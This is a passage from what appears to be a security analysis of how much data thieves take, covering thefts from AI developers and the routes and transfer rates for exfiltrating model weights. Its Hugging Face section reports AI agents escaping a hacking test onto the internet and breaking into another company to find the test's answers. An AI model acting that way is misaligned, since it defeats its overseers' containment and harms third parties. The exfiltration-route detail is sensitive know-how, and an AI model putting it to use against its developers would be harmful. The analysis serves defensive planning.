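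Reported figures also count different things. Martin's 50 TB was the amount of data investigators seized. *Missing Epstein Files*, an article in the partisan outlet The New American, quotes an FBI agent's statement that "500 terabytes of data was gone" after a 2023 intrusion into a field office's evidence store. The agent recovered about 400 TB. The statement describes data missing from the servers, which an intruder can delete without copying. Without that context, readers could easily mistake the incident for one of the largest thefts on record.

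Compression can change a figure severalfold when the stolen files are text. Thieves often compress files before sending them, so if they stole 30 TB of an AI developer's text logs, 6 to 10 TB might have crossed the network. The thieves would probably advertise 30 TB, while a defender who measured the outgoing traffic would find 6 to 10 TB, and both figures could be right. The two figures would be much closer for weights and recordings, which compress less.

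Comparisons with printed pages are unreliable because sources convert data to pages at such different rates that the same terabyte could be 10 million pages or 500 million. The prosecutors in Martin's case counted 10,000 pages to a gigabyte, and the CIA's task force counted about 65,000. *Hackers steal one million gigabytes of data* (2026), a briefing on the Telus theft by the security consultancy S-RM, used a rate that works out at 500,000.

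The Telus case is useful for trying these tests. Telus Digital, a Canadian company that runs call centres and other services for large businesses, disclosed a breach in March 2026. A criminal group called ShinyHunters claimed responsibility and said it had taken at least 700 TB and possibly 1 PB, according to ThaiCERT's *ShinyHunters Claims Theft of Up to 1 Petabyte of Data from Telus* (2026). The 300 TB gap between those figures is more than twice the sum of all the government figures in the table, even at their highest. Telus Digital confirmed the intrusion but not the volume.

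ShinyHunters had a strong incentive to exaggerate how much it stole from Telus Digital. SC Media's *Telus Digital affirms hack following ShinyHunters assertions* reported that the group demanded $65 million, which the company refused to pay. But the group had recently claimed only 12 GB from the identity protection firm Aura, according to S-RM, so it does not claim an enormous amount in every theft.

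SC Media described the breach as lasting months. If the copying took three months, 1 PB would need an average of about 1 Gbit/s, a fifth of the rate implied at Tianjin. That rate is possible. The group said it had used stolen credentials for the company's Google Cloud account, and large cloud storage services can deliver data much faster.

The type of data is also consistent with a petabyte. Cybersecurity Dive reported that samples given to journalists included call-centre recordings. At 29 MB for half an hour of speech, a petabyte holds about 34 million half-hour recordings. Ten thousand staff who each spent five hours a day on calls would generate that many in about a year. A company of this kind could therefore hold that much audio, unlike a firm whose files were mostly contracts and spreadsheets.

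The claim passes the tests that could have ruled it out, but it remains unconfirmed. The samples prove that the group had some recordings, and nobody outside the group and the company can say how many. S-RM nevertheless presented the petabyte as fact and suggested that such a volume might mean the thieves were using AI to sort the stolen data. An unconfirmed volume is poor evidence of that, though AI may well make large, indiscriminate thefts more worthwhile.

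The volume of data stolen in an extortion case is hard to confirm. Companies that report a breach usually have to say how many people it affected and what kinds of information it exposed, but not how much data the thieves took. If the thieves publish the files, the best check is often to download and measure them, though the published files may be only part of what was stolen.

### Thefts missing from the record

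An unknown number of thefts are missing from the public record, probably more of them by states than by criminals. An extortionist has to tell the victim and a seller has to advertise, but an intelligence service loses its advantage if anyone finds out. The CIA's task force wrote that if the thief had given the data to a foreign state instead of WikiLeaks, the agency might still not have known of the loss, and that the same was true of most data on similar systems. James Lewis, who directed a commission on cybersecurity policy at a Washington research centre, told Michigan Public in 2010 that some people saw the known attacks on US networks as "only one event, ongoing for years", which defenders occasionally stumbled on.

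Cases made public in 2026 fit that description. In August, US authorities accused a group backed by the Chinese government of hacking operations dating back to 2018 (de Guzman, 2026, *U.S. Says Chinese Hackers Targeted Senate, NASA, Hospitals, and More*). The group had targeted hundreds of organisations in the United States, according to *FBI says Chinese hacking group targeted US government agencies for years* (The Pulse of NH). In a June affidavit about Void Blizzard, a hacking group that Microsoft has linked to Russia, the FBI (2026) said it had verified intrusions at eleven US companies and believed these were "only a fraction" of the victims nationwide.

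Some thefts become known only because someone steals data from the thieves. In February 2026 someone posted files from Integrity Technology Group, a Chinese company that the US Treasury had sanctioned for its part in hacking. SpyCloud found that one folder was labelled as stolen data and appeared to contain material from several victims, including an Indian state telephone company.

Even a victim that knows of an intrusion may not know what it lost. Hackers planted malware at Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that was once the world's fastest, and stole login details for more than 4,500 users. Its operator, the research institute RIKEN, did not know what data had left the network (Udinmwen, 2026, *Hackers infiltrate Japan's former world-leading Fugaku supercomputer*). A case like this provides no figure for a table of stolen data volumes, although the loss could be anything from a list of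 passwords to many terabytes.

The thefts missing from the record may include small ones as well as large ones, because news coverage favours huge numbers and spies who know what they want may take very little. Jones (2026), in *China-nexus actor steals thousands of documents in monthslong exploitation campaign*, reported a theft measured in documents. At a megabyte each, several thousand documents come to a few gigabytes, less than a thousandth of what Lord described in 2006. An average of the volumes reported in the press would overstate the typical theft and could still miss the largest ones.

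For the same reason, the record can't show how likely a large theft from an AI developer is, only what size would be realistic. The government figures suggest a range from hundreds of gigabytes to a few tens of terabytes for a patient state service or insider, and none of these cases is a confirmed theft of petabytes. An AI developer has faster connections and far more data than the Pentagon's unclassified network had in 2006, so an intruder could take more. But a well-secured developer also has the monitoring that the CIA's development network lacked, which should leave the intruder less time.

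## What has been taken from AI companies

As of December 2026, no AI developer or government has publicly confirmed that anyone stole the weights of a leading closed model. The confirmed losses are mostly code, designs, credentials, customer records and chat transcripts, in small or unpublished volumes.

That is weak evidence that the weights are safe. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on protecting developers' internal models, puts the leading companies' defences at roughly SL3, which is not meant to stop states. A state service that got in would also have good reason to keep it secret. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Such warnings are evidence of intent, but they don't show that anything was taken.

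The table lists the main public cases. One is an accidental exposure with no known theft, and the last involves no break-in.

| Case | Data | Volume | Who took it | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–23 | Designs for AI chips and computing clusters | More than 1,000 files | Employee | Employer's investigation |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Staff discussions of the company's technology | Unknown | Outside hacker | Press report a year later |
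| Meta, 2023 | Weights of four early models | About 235 GB | Probably someone with authorised access | Public posting |
| Microsoft, 2020–23 | Staff backups, messages, passwords | 38 TB exposed | Nobody, as far as is known | Outside researchers |
| Mercor, 2026 | Customer data, AI training information | Unconfirmed | Criminal group, by its own claim | Claim and company disclosure |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Test files, code, credentials | About 0.75 GB in two known files, plus code | OpenAI's AI agents | Victim's monitoring |
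| Fireworks AI, October 2026 | Credentials, billing records, datasets, incomplete weights | Tens of thousands of files in the second breach | Criminal group | Company's own detection |
| Distillation, since late 2024 | Model outputs | Billions of tokens | Six Chinese companies, according to US agencies | Government advisory |

### Weights that did get out

In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted them on the forum 4chan. The four models had about 117 billion parameters in total, or about 235 GB at 16 bits per parameter.

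The French developer Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had released a compressed copy of an older model. The model had 70 billion parameters, so a copy at 5 bits per parameter would take up about 44 GB.

Limits on the developer's outgoing traffic could not have prevented either leak, because the developer had already sent the weights out. When a partner holds the data, the rate r and time t in the formula are those of the partner's network.

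Outsiders have also taken weights by breaking into a much smaller company, NovelAI, a start-up that sells story and image generation. NovelAI confirmed the break-in in October 2022, and its image model, which took up only a few gigabytes, then circulated online. Even the LLaMA files were less than a sixth of the 1.5 TB that a three-trillion-parameter model needs at 4 bits. The absence of larger leaks or thefts is consistent with the idea that size protects weights, but leading developers also guard their models better than a start-up does.

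### Ideas and code

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied files about the company's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into one training system. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to the US Department of Justice, Ding uploaded more than a thousand files to a personal account over about a year from May 2022, while secretly working with Chinese technology companies.

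If the files averaged a megabyte, they totaled about a gigabyte, or less than 3 MB a day. Monitoring traffic volume could not detect so little data. Google found the uploads in December 2023 by searching its records after learning that Ding had presented at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of a start-up.

The intrusion at OpenAI in early 2023 probably involved even less data. The New York Times first reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into an internal messaging system and taken details from a forum where employees discussed new technology, but had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. A hundred thousand forum messages of 500 characters each would take up 50 MB, so a large part of a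 company's technical discussion could be stolen in the time it takes to send a few photographs.

In March 2026, Anthropic published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, through a packaging error. *Last Week in AI Security* (2026) put its length at 500,000 lines, or about 20 MB at 40 characters a line.

### Thirty-eight terabytes left open

The largest figure in the table is for an exposure at Microsoft. The company's AI researchers had put a link in a public code repository so that others could download training data, but the link gave access to the whole storage account. The security company Wiz, which found the mistake in June 2023, reported that the account held 38 TB, including backups of two employees' computers, passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. Microsoft closed the link within two days of Wiz's warning and said the link had exposed no customer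 data.

There is no public evidence that a thief copied anything in this case, though people sometimes cite it as a 38 TB leak. It is better evidence about A, the reachable data, because it shows that one badly configured link can expose tens of terabytes, even at a company with a large security staff. The link had been public since 2020. Copying the whole account would take three and a half days at 1 Gbit/s, or three years at an average of about 3 Mbit/s. If a thief had found the link, the size of the account would have been the only real limit on the loss.

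### Hugging Face

In July 2026 a group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. The agents ran on OpenAI's models and were taking a test of hacking ability inside OpenAI's research environment. They escaped onto the internet and looked for the test's answers.

Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, as summarized in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog. The agents spent the first part of that time on other companies' systems. They were inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*.

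OpenAI's technical report names two private files that the agents took, of 16 MB and 731 MB. The agents also downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, internal network and messaging. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets apparently linked to the test. SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach*, which corrects OpenAI's first account, reports that network restrictions blocked their attempts to get into the platform's main database.

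A 1 Gbit/s line could transfer the two files in six seconds and 27 TB in two and a half days. The agents took so little because they wanted the answers to a test. A human thief with the same access might have tried to take far more, so the small volume taken in one incident is a poor guide to how much another intruder could take.

The file sizes are unusually precise for a public case because the attacker's records survived. A victim normally has only its own records, but here OpenAI could examine its own agents' activity, and Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine they had used. The count still has gaps because Hugging Face could reconstruct only the actions it recovered, and OpenAI (2026) found that the agents had also used an account on another service to store data.

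Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days after the intrusion ended, mentioned only a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The code repositories were reported later. Victims' early statements often describe less than investigators eventually find, so estimates based on first disclosures tend to be too low.

### Fireworks AI and its customers

Fireworks AI runs open-weight models for more than 10,000 customers and lets them train their own versions. On 6 October 2026, it found that someone was using its internal credentials. In its first bulletin, Fireworks said the intruder had reached keys and tokens that customers had stored with it, and that it had no evidence of access to models or datasets (David 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*). A month later, after outside investigators had examined the case, Fireworks said the intruder had also reached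 billing records and, for a limited set of accounts, datasets and incomplete model weights.

The second breach came through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. Attackers hit the provider on 23 October, and the next day an intruder used it to reach those machines. The breach included tens of thousands of files, some with customer data, according to an unnamed person quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

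It is hard to estimate the volume of stolen data from the number of files. Thirty thousand files would come to 30 GB at 1 MB each and 3 TB at 100 MB each. The time available for copying gives a better upper limit. Fireworks detected the intrusion on the day it happened, as 杨 (2026) reported in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, so even a full day of copying at 1 Gbit/s could have removed at most 10.8 TB. A research machine may have a much faster connection, which would raise the limit.

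Of the 2026 cases, the one involving incomplete weights comes closest to a theft of models. But the weights belonged to Fireworks' customers, and if those customers had adapted open-weight models, much of each file would already have been available for free.

Three of those customers have described losses of their own:

- **Uber:** an attacker used the vendor's valid credentials on 7 October to read drivers' licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for it. Uber's alerts never went off. The company cut the connection on 9 October, after the vendor warned it.
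- **Cursor:** a key that this maker of programming tools had given Fireworks opened a store of traces, the step-by-step records of what its coding agents did. Some traces contained passwords or keys, and these led to a tampered version of a popular extension, which Cursor's servers distributed for about 11 hours.
- **Notion:** the attackers accessed AI chat transcripts from fewer than 1 per cent of customer workspaces, most of which could not be linked to a particular customer, according to Arghire (2026), in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*.

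All three trace their incidents to Fireworks, but David points out that no public statement confirms a single intrusion behind them.

Notion's loss seems to conflict with Fireworks' statement that it had no evidence of leaked prompts or outputs and by default keeps none of the text that passes through its service. A likely explanation is that Notion also used Fireworks to sort past conversations into categories, which requires a stored dataset. A developer that counts only the data in its main log store can miss such copies, which staff and suppliers make for analysis.

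### Thieves who want access

Fireworks linked the first breach to a well-known criminal group that practises LLMjacking, which means stealing access to AI models and reselling it while the victim pays for the computing. Google's incident responders reported fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*).

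A thief in this business needs an access key, which is a line of text. With a stolen key, the thief can use the victim's chips, while a thief who copied terabytes of weights would have to find somewhere to store them and expensive chips to run them on. These criminals have little reason to try to steal weights in bulk unless they have a buyer. They may still copy datasets and transcripts they come across, for extortion or sale.

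Outsiders can also get access through contractors. *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*, a second-hand account on the investment site Value the Markets, reports that a small group got into a restricted Anthropic model on the day the company announced it, partly through accounts that a contractor's staff shared. If the report is right, the group could use the model without taking its weights.

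Other suppliers have lost data about the developers' customers and methods. In November 2025, OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* disclosed a breach at Mixpanel, a company that analysed the use of OpenAI's website. The breach affected users of OpenAI's API and a limited number of ChatGPT users.

In March 2026, attackers breached Mercor through LiteLLM, a widely used open-source tool. Mercor recruits experts to write and grade training material for AI developers. The breach exposed customer data and AI training information, and Meta halted its work with the company, according to a machine-written entry in an incident database, OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026). The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed responsibility. A contractor like Mercor may hold only a few gigabytes for each developer, but those files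 can reveal what the developer is teaching its next model.

### Distillation, which needs no break-in

A company can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking the model many questions and training its own model on the answers. Developers often do this with their own models, and many consider it a normal research method, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing products. A company that distills another's model gets none of the original weights, has to pay for its own training, and copies only the abilities that its questions draw out.

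In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing this on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory (2026) says the six companies have extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. It also alleges that Moonshot used a significant amount of output from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

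At 4 bytes a token, ten billion tokens come to about 40 GB, less than 3 per cent of the size of Kimi K3's file. OpenAI's API handled that many tokens in less than two minutes at its October 2025 rate. The answers leave by the same route as other customers' answers. A limit on total outgoing traffic would not stop distillation, and the agencies instead recommend looking for unusual accounts and patterns of use.

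The advisory says that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek drew on a number of US models, but those it lists include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The general accusation could still be correct.

The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique. They object to the scale of these campaigns and to the use of proxy services to get around the American companies' terms and regional restrictions. They also say distillation is central to how the six companies develop their models.

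If the agencies are right, demand for what US models can do is strong, but the same companies would not necessarily steal weights. Distillation is a cheaper and less risky way to get part of the benefit, which could reduce the demand for a break-in. Better defences against distillation could increase that demand.

The advisory is more directly relevant to logs, since it lists extracting models' reasoning text among the companies' tactics. A thief with access to a developer's log store could copy 40 GB of that text in less than six minutes at 1 Gbit/s, without sending the model millions of requests.

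### Which data, and whose

Credentials appear in more of these cases than any other kind of data. They add almost nothing to the volume stolen, but they can raise A for the next theft. At Cursor, one key gave access to a store of traces, and passwords in those traces gave access to something else. An estimate that treats each intrusion as separate will leave out this effect, and the first theft may be too small to notice.

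Most of the intrusions in 2025 and 2026 were at suppliers and shared platforms rather than at the leading developers. Suppliers may be easier to break into, and breaching one that serves thousands of companies can expose many victims at once. But a supplier usually holds only part of each customer's data, so a breach there is more likely to expose transcripts, datasets and keys than a leading developer's weights. A developer estimating its exposure should estimate A separately for each supplier.

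Eight cases are too few to show how often each kind of theft happens, and disclosure rules distort the sample. Many places require companies to notify people whose personal data they lose, which is why Uber filed notices with state attorneys general. A developer that lost only weights or research notes might have no such duty. Thefts of customer records from suppliers are therefore more likely to become public than thefts of models from developers.

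## The routes by which data leaves, and how fast each can carry it

Once an intruder can read the data, the usable rate, r, depends mostly on the route out. Capacity ranges from a few gigabytes a day to more than 100 TB in a single trip. Very few victims have published measured rates, so the ranges below are planning assumptions based on the speed of ordinary equipment and checked against public cases where possible.

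### Why the headline speed is rarely the usable rate

Stolen data moves only as fast as the slowest equipment it passes through, which could be the storage system that holds it, the machine the intruder controls, the internal network, the outgoing line or the receiving machine elsewhere.

Suppose an office has a 10 Gbit/s line, which could carry 108 TB a day. Staff use 6 Gbit/s of it, leaving 4 Gbit/s free. The computer that the intruder controls has a 1 Gbit/s network port, and the receiving server can accept only 500 Mbit/s. If the copying runs for six hours a day, the intruder gets 1.35 TB a day, a little over 1 per cent of the line's daily capacity.

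Distance also slows a transfer, because a single connection can send only a limited amount of data before the far end confirms receipt. With a limit of 4 MB and a round trip of 0.15 seconds, the speed can't exceed 4 ÷ 0.15, or about 27 MB a second (213 Mbit/s), however fast the line is. Using several connections at once raises the total speed until another part of the route becomes the limit.

Storage limits the transfer rate on some systems more than on others. One hard drive reads about 0.25 GB a second, or 2 Gbit/s, so an old office file server may be slower than the line it is connected to. A training cluster reads far faster because it spreads its files over many drives, so the limit is the outgoing line or the receiving end.

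The table gives the ceilings for network links and storage devices. The last column uses 1.5 TB, the size of a three-trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter.

| Link or device | Speed | Most it can carry | Time to copy 1.5 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network link | 100 Mbit/s | 1.08 TB a day | 33 hours |
| Network link | 1 Gbit/s | 10.8 TB a day | 3.3 hours |
| Network link | 10 Gbit/s | 108 TB a day | 20 minutes |
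| Network link | 100 Gbit/s | 1,080 TB a day | 2 minutes |
| MicroSD card | about 0.1 GB/s | 2 TB | 4.2 hours |
| Portable hard drive | about 0.13 GB/s | 6 TB | 3.2 hours |
| Portable solid-state drive | about 1 GB/s | 8 TB | 25 minutes |
| Full-size hard drive | about 0.25 GB/s | over 30 TB | 1.7 hours |
| Largest server solid-state drives | about 3 GB/s | about 245 TB | 8 minutes |

The device capacities are approximate maximums for products on sale. The times assume a constant write speed, but many portable drives slow down partway through a long copy.

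One of the few recorded rates for a real data theft comes from the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. Bloomberg reported that the criminals took nearly 100 GB in two hours. That is about 111 Mbit/s, a small fraction of what a large company's internet line can carry. At that rate, they would have taken about 1.2 TB in a day.

### The routes compared

| Route | What limits it | Planning rate | Where it leaves a trace |
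|---|---|---|---|
| Office network | Line, computer's port, receiving end | 0.1–5 TB a day | Outgoing traffic records; bulk reading on file servers |
| Research network with an open way out | Line, receiving end | 10–100 TB a day | The same |
| Cloud account, with stolen credentials | Provider's quotas and storage speed | 10–100 TB a day | Provider's access logs; the bill |
| Supplier or file-transfer product | What the supplier holds; its line | 1–10 TB a day | Mostly the supplier's logs |
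| Hidden in the product's outputs | Volume of outputs; number of accounts collecting them | Under 0.1 TB a day | Content of outputs; odd customer accounts |
| Storage carried out by a person | Drive size; workstation's port | 1–8 TB a day | Device records; bulk reading |
| Physical access to a data centre | Number and size of drives; encryption | 10 TB to several hundred, once | Missing hardware; entry records |

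### Out through the office or research network

In the most familiar kind of theft, an intruder controls a computer inside the company, gathers files on it and sends them over the internet. The traffic is usually encrypted, like nearly all web traffic, and often goes to a storage service that many companies use legitimately. A defender may be unable to read it but can see how much each machine sent, where and when. File servers can also record that one account suddenly read thousands of files it had never opened.

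The planning range of 0.1 to 5 TB a day corresponds to roughly 10 to 500 Mbit/s, with the Colonial Pipeline rate near the middle on a logarithmic scale. Exfiltrating a 4-bit copy of a three-trillion-parameter model would take about seven hours at the top of the range and 15 days at the bottom.

A research network can be much faster because it has to move datasets and checkpoints between sites. Moving 10 TB a day requires about 0.9 Gbit/s, and 100 TB a day requires about 9 Gbit/s. An intruder can reach these rates only by finding an open connection to the outside, and a developer that isolates its training systems tries to avoid leaving one.

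The intruder may not need that connection if a copy exists somewhere less protected. RAND estimated the chance of a successful attack through an extra, less secure copy of sensitive data at 40–60 per cent for criminal groups and more than 80 per cent for states. The transfer speed then depends on where the copy is. If someone has put a copy of a model on an office server, it could leave through the office line, even if the original is in the best-guarded cluster.

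### From one cloud account to another

Many companies keep their data in storage rented from a cloud provider. A thief with a valid password or key can sign in from anywhere and copy data to their own account. Because the provider's machines copy the data, the victim's office connection doesn't limit the transfer, which may not appear in the victim's traffic records. The remaining limits are the provider's quotas, the speed of the storage and what the stolen credential can access.

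The best-known example is the 2024 thefts from customers of Snowflake, whose service companies use to store and analyse large tables of data. The attackers logged in with passwords that malware had collected from the computers of customers' staff and contractors, in some cases years earlier, and the accounts did not require a second login step. Snowflake and the security company Mandiant notified about 165 organisations that they might be affected.

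Sellers claimed to have 1.3 TB of data from the ticket company Ticketmaster and 3 TB from the retailer Advance Auto Parts. At 100 Mbit/s, copying 1.3 TB takes only 29 hours. AT&T said thieves had copied call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers between 14 and 25 April. The thieves had enough time that the reachable data, A, probably limited the losses more than transfer speed did. Customer tables are small compared with model files, and a thief with 11 days of access to stored checkpoints could have taken over 100 TB at 1 Gbit/s.

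A thief can also take more data by copying from many accounts at once. Copying from 165 accounts at 100 Mbit/s each would bring in 178 TB a day, though each victim would lose only about 1 TB of that. One developer's loss therefore depends on how many of its own accounts the thief can open.

The closest equivalent in 2025 used this route by way of a supplier. In August, attackers stole access tokens, which work like passwords for software, from Drift, a sales chatbot owned by the company Salesloft. Over about ten days, they used the tokens to export records from customers' databases at Salesforce, a provider of sales software. Google's researchers said the theft might affect more than 700 organisations. The attackers searched the records for more credentials, and the internet company Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the text stolen from it. The alleged theft from Telus Digital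 in 2026 also began with stolen cloud credentials. If the claimed petabyte is accurate, the data left at an average of about 1 Gbit/s, the bottom of the planning range.

Cloud providers' logs can record who read which file, if the customer has turned on that logging and keeps the records. A large transfer also appears on the customer's bill. At list prices of roughly 5 to 9 cents a gigabyte, sending 100 TB to the internet adds $5,000 to $9,000, which a developer that spends millions a month on computing could easily miss.

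### Through a supplier or a shared file-transfer product

Companies use file-transfer products to exchange large files with payroll firms, lawyers and contractors. These products are attractive targets because they are reachable from the internet and collect sensitive files in one place. On 27 May 2023, a criminal group called Cl0p began exploiting a previously unknown flaw in one such product, MOVEit. Its maker, Progress Software, announced the flaw and released a patch on 31 May. The security company Emsisoft eventually counted more than 2,700 affected organisations and about 95 million affected people.

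Some victims had never used MOVEit. The BBC, British Airways and the pharmacy chain Boots lost staff records because their payroll supplier, Zellis, used it. Mandiant found that in some cases the theft began within minutes of the break-in.

A transfer server with a 1 Gbit/s line could send out 43 TB in the four days before the fix. Most servers would have held far less, since they store files in transit rather than a company's whole archive. Cl0p's own capacity to receive data could also have limited the theft. Nobody has published the total stolen, but if 2,700 organisations had each lost 100 GB in those four days, Cl0p would have had to receive 270 TB, at an average of more than 6 Gbit/s.

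Cl0p ran a similar campaign in 2025 against Oracle's E-Business Suite, software that large organisations use for finance and staff records. The group was exploiting an unknown flaw by August, and Oracle released a fix on 4 October, so the thieves had about eight weeks instead of four days. At the same 1 Gbit/s, they could have copied about 600 TB from one victim in that time. Such a system normally holds far less, so A would have set the limit.

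The 2026 breaches at Fireworks AI and Mercor are closer examples for an AI developer, because those suppliers held datasets, incomplete weights or training information. Most traces of such a theft are in the supplier's records, so the developer may see no unusual traffic and first hear of the theft from the supplier or the thieves.

Human attention can also limit this route. In the SolarWinds espionage campaign, which came to light in 2020, about 18,000 organisations installed a tampered software update. The attackers went further at only a small fraction of them, directing each of those intrusions by hand. AI agents that can sort through a victim's files could loosen this limit.

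### Hidden in the product's normal outputs

An inference server has to send answers to customers, so its outbound connection is always open. An intruder who controlled the server could in principle hide pieces of a file in those answers and collect them through ordinary customer accounts. How much the intruder could take depends on the total volume of output, the share of it that can carry hidden data without spoiling the answers, and the number of accounts collecting it. If a service sent out 3 TB of text a day and 1 per cent of it carried stolen data, the intruder would get 30 GB a day.

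No public incident report describes a theft of weights by this route. The nearest real activity is distillation, in which another company wants the answers themselves. RAND also lists model extraction, working out a model's weights from its answers, and gives even the top state operations only a 40–60 per cent chance of succeeding. Total traffic looks normal in all these cases, so a defender has to look at the content of the answers and which accounts receive them.

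### On storage carried out by a person

Someone with legitimate access can copy files to a drive and carry the drive out. Harold Martin's case shows how much one person can accumulate over many years. The CIA's 2016 loss came from a network without effective controls on removable storage.

Carrying out one 8 TB portable drive a day moves as much data as a network connection of about 740 Mbit/s running around the clock. Filling the drive may be harder than carrying it out, because copying 8 TB through a workstation's 1 Gbit/s port takes almost 18 hours, and an eight-hour working day allows only 3.6 TB. A 2 TB memory card the size of a fingernail can still hold a compressed model of 1.5 TB.

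Data carried out on a portable drive doesn't cross the outgoing network line, so traffic records won't show it and limits on outgoing traffic won't slow it. The workstation can record that someone attached a device, and the file server can record an unusual amount of reading. Many developers also restrict portable storage, and a drive's capacity is irrelevant if the computer is set to block writing to it.

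Portable devices can also provide a way in. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an outsider full remote control of the computer it is plugged into. The intruder would still need one of the other routes to get large files out.

### From inside a data centre

A thief in the building could remove drives that already hold the data, which saves the time of copying it. The volume depends on how many drives the thief can carry. One of the largest server drives can hold the 160 TB checkpoint of a ten-trillion-parameter model.

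Stolen drives are often less useful than their size suggests. Most well-run data centres encrypt them, so a thief without the keys gets nothing readable. Large storage systems also spread each file over many drives, so one drive may hold only fragments. An inference server is a better target in this respect because its own drive may hold a complete copy of a model. Theft is also hard to hide because a missing drive usually triggers an alert within minutes.

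Robbers have taken equipment from data centres. In 2007 a gang attacked the night manager of C I Host's Chicago hosting centre and stole at least 20 servers. They may have wanted only the hardware, and an AI developer's site should have more guards than a hosting centre did in 2007.

Someone near the equipment can also eavesdrop without taking anything. A cable tap can copy data as fast as the cable carries it, but it captures only what others send, which is usually encrypted. Equipment also gives off faint electrical and radio signals that can reveal what it is processing. If these signals leaked 10 kilobits a second, a generous assumption, an eavesdropper would collect 108 MB a day. That is plenty for passwords and encryption keys, but a 1.5 TB model would take 38 years.

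### Which attackers can use which methods

The most detailed public assessment of how attackers reach data before they can take it out is RAND's 2024 list of 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to a model's weights, in nine categories. RAND scored each vector from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. Each score covers a 20-percentage-point range in the chance of success, from up to 20 per cent for a 1 to more than 80 per cent for a 5.

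The table shows how many vectors in each category scored 4 or 5, meaning a chance of at least 60 per cent.

| Category | Vectors | Criminal groups and insiders (OC3) | Standard state operations (OC4) | Top state operations (OC5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
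| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Access to hard-to-reach data or networks | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| **All** | **38** | **13** | **18** | **29** |

By these scores, criminal groups can do most of what the office, cloud and supplier routes require. They can trick staff into giving up passwords, use exposed credentials, exploit software flaws and attack through products the company uses. RAND also judged that they have a good chance of bribing or extorting an employee, which would let them use the portable-storage route.

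RAND scored nine vectors at 1 for every class below the state level, although it gives the number as eight in its text. They include getting past a building's access controls, breaking into protected hardware and placing an agent in the company as a new employee. Placing an agent scored 1 for criminal groups, 3 for standard state operations and 5 for the top ones. Physical access to a data centre is therefore mainly a concern about states, but OC3 also includes insiders, and RAND scored direct physical access to sensitive systems at 3 for that class.

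In its scores, RAND counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remained. A theft that needs three independent steps, each with a 70 per cent chance, succeeds about a third of the time. Repeated attempts raise the odds, since ten independent tries at 20 per cent each give an 89 per cent chance of at least one success. RAND also assumed the victim was an average technology company at SL1, except where a vector targets a specific defence, so a well-secured developer should do better than most of the scores suggest.

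### How RAND made the ratings, and how they have aged

RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government security specialists. They gave initial estimates, commented on drafts and then discussed the scores in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. The published figures are rough averages of their opinions, which RAND calls a "center of mass", after setting aside opinions that contradicted documented attacks.

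The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and the less capable attackers, but differed widely on physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and what states can do. The scores that separate states from criminals are therefore among the least certain. RAND thought its assessment might understate the threat, partly because many of the national security experts it consulted said the public never hears of most top-level state attacks. States can also reuse tools they have already paid for, so a single operation may cost them much less than it would cost a newcomer.

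Some of the scores RAND gave in 2024 now look too low. In May 2025, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 experts to rate 44 vectors in the same nine categories, this time for the theft of research ideas. The experts judged social engineering, exposed credentials, misconfigured systems and attacks through software suppliers feasible even for amateurs. RAND had given amateurs 2 for misconfiguration and 1 for tampering with code that a company builds into its own software.

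The two sets of ratings are not directly comparable, in part because research ideas are in more places than weights and are easier to carry away. Another reason is that the 2025 experts gave yes-or-no answers, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues converted to a five-point scale. A high score may therefore reflect broad agreement that an attack is possible more than a high chance of success.

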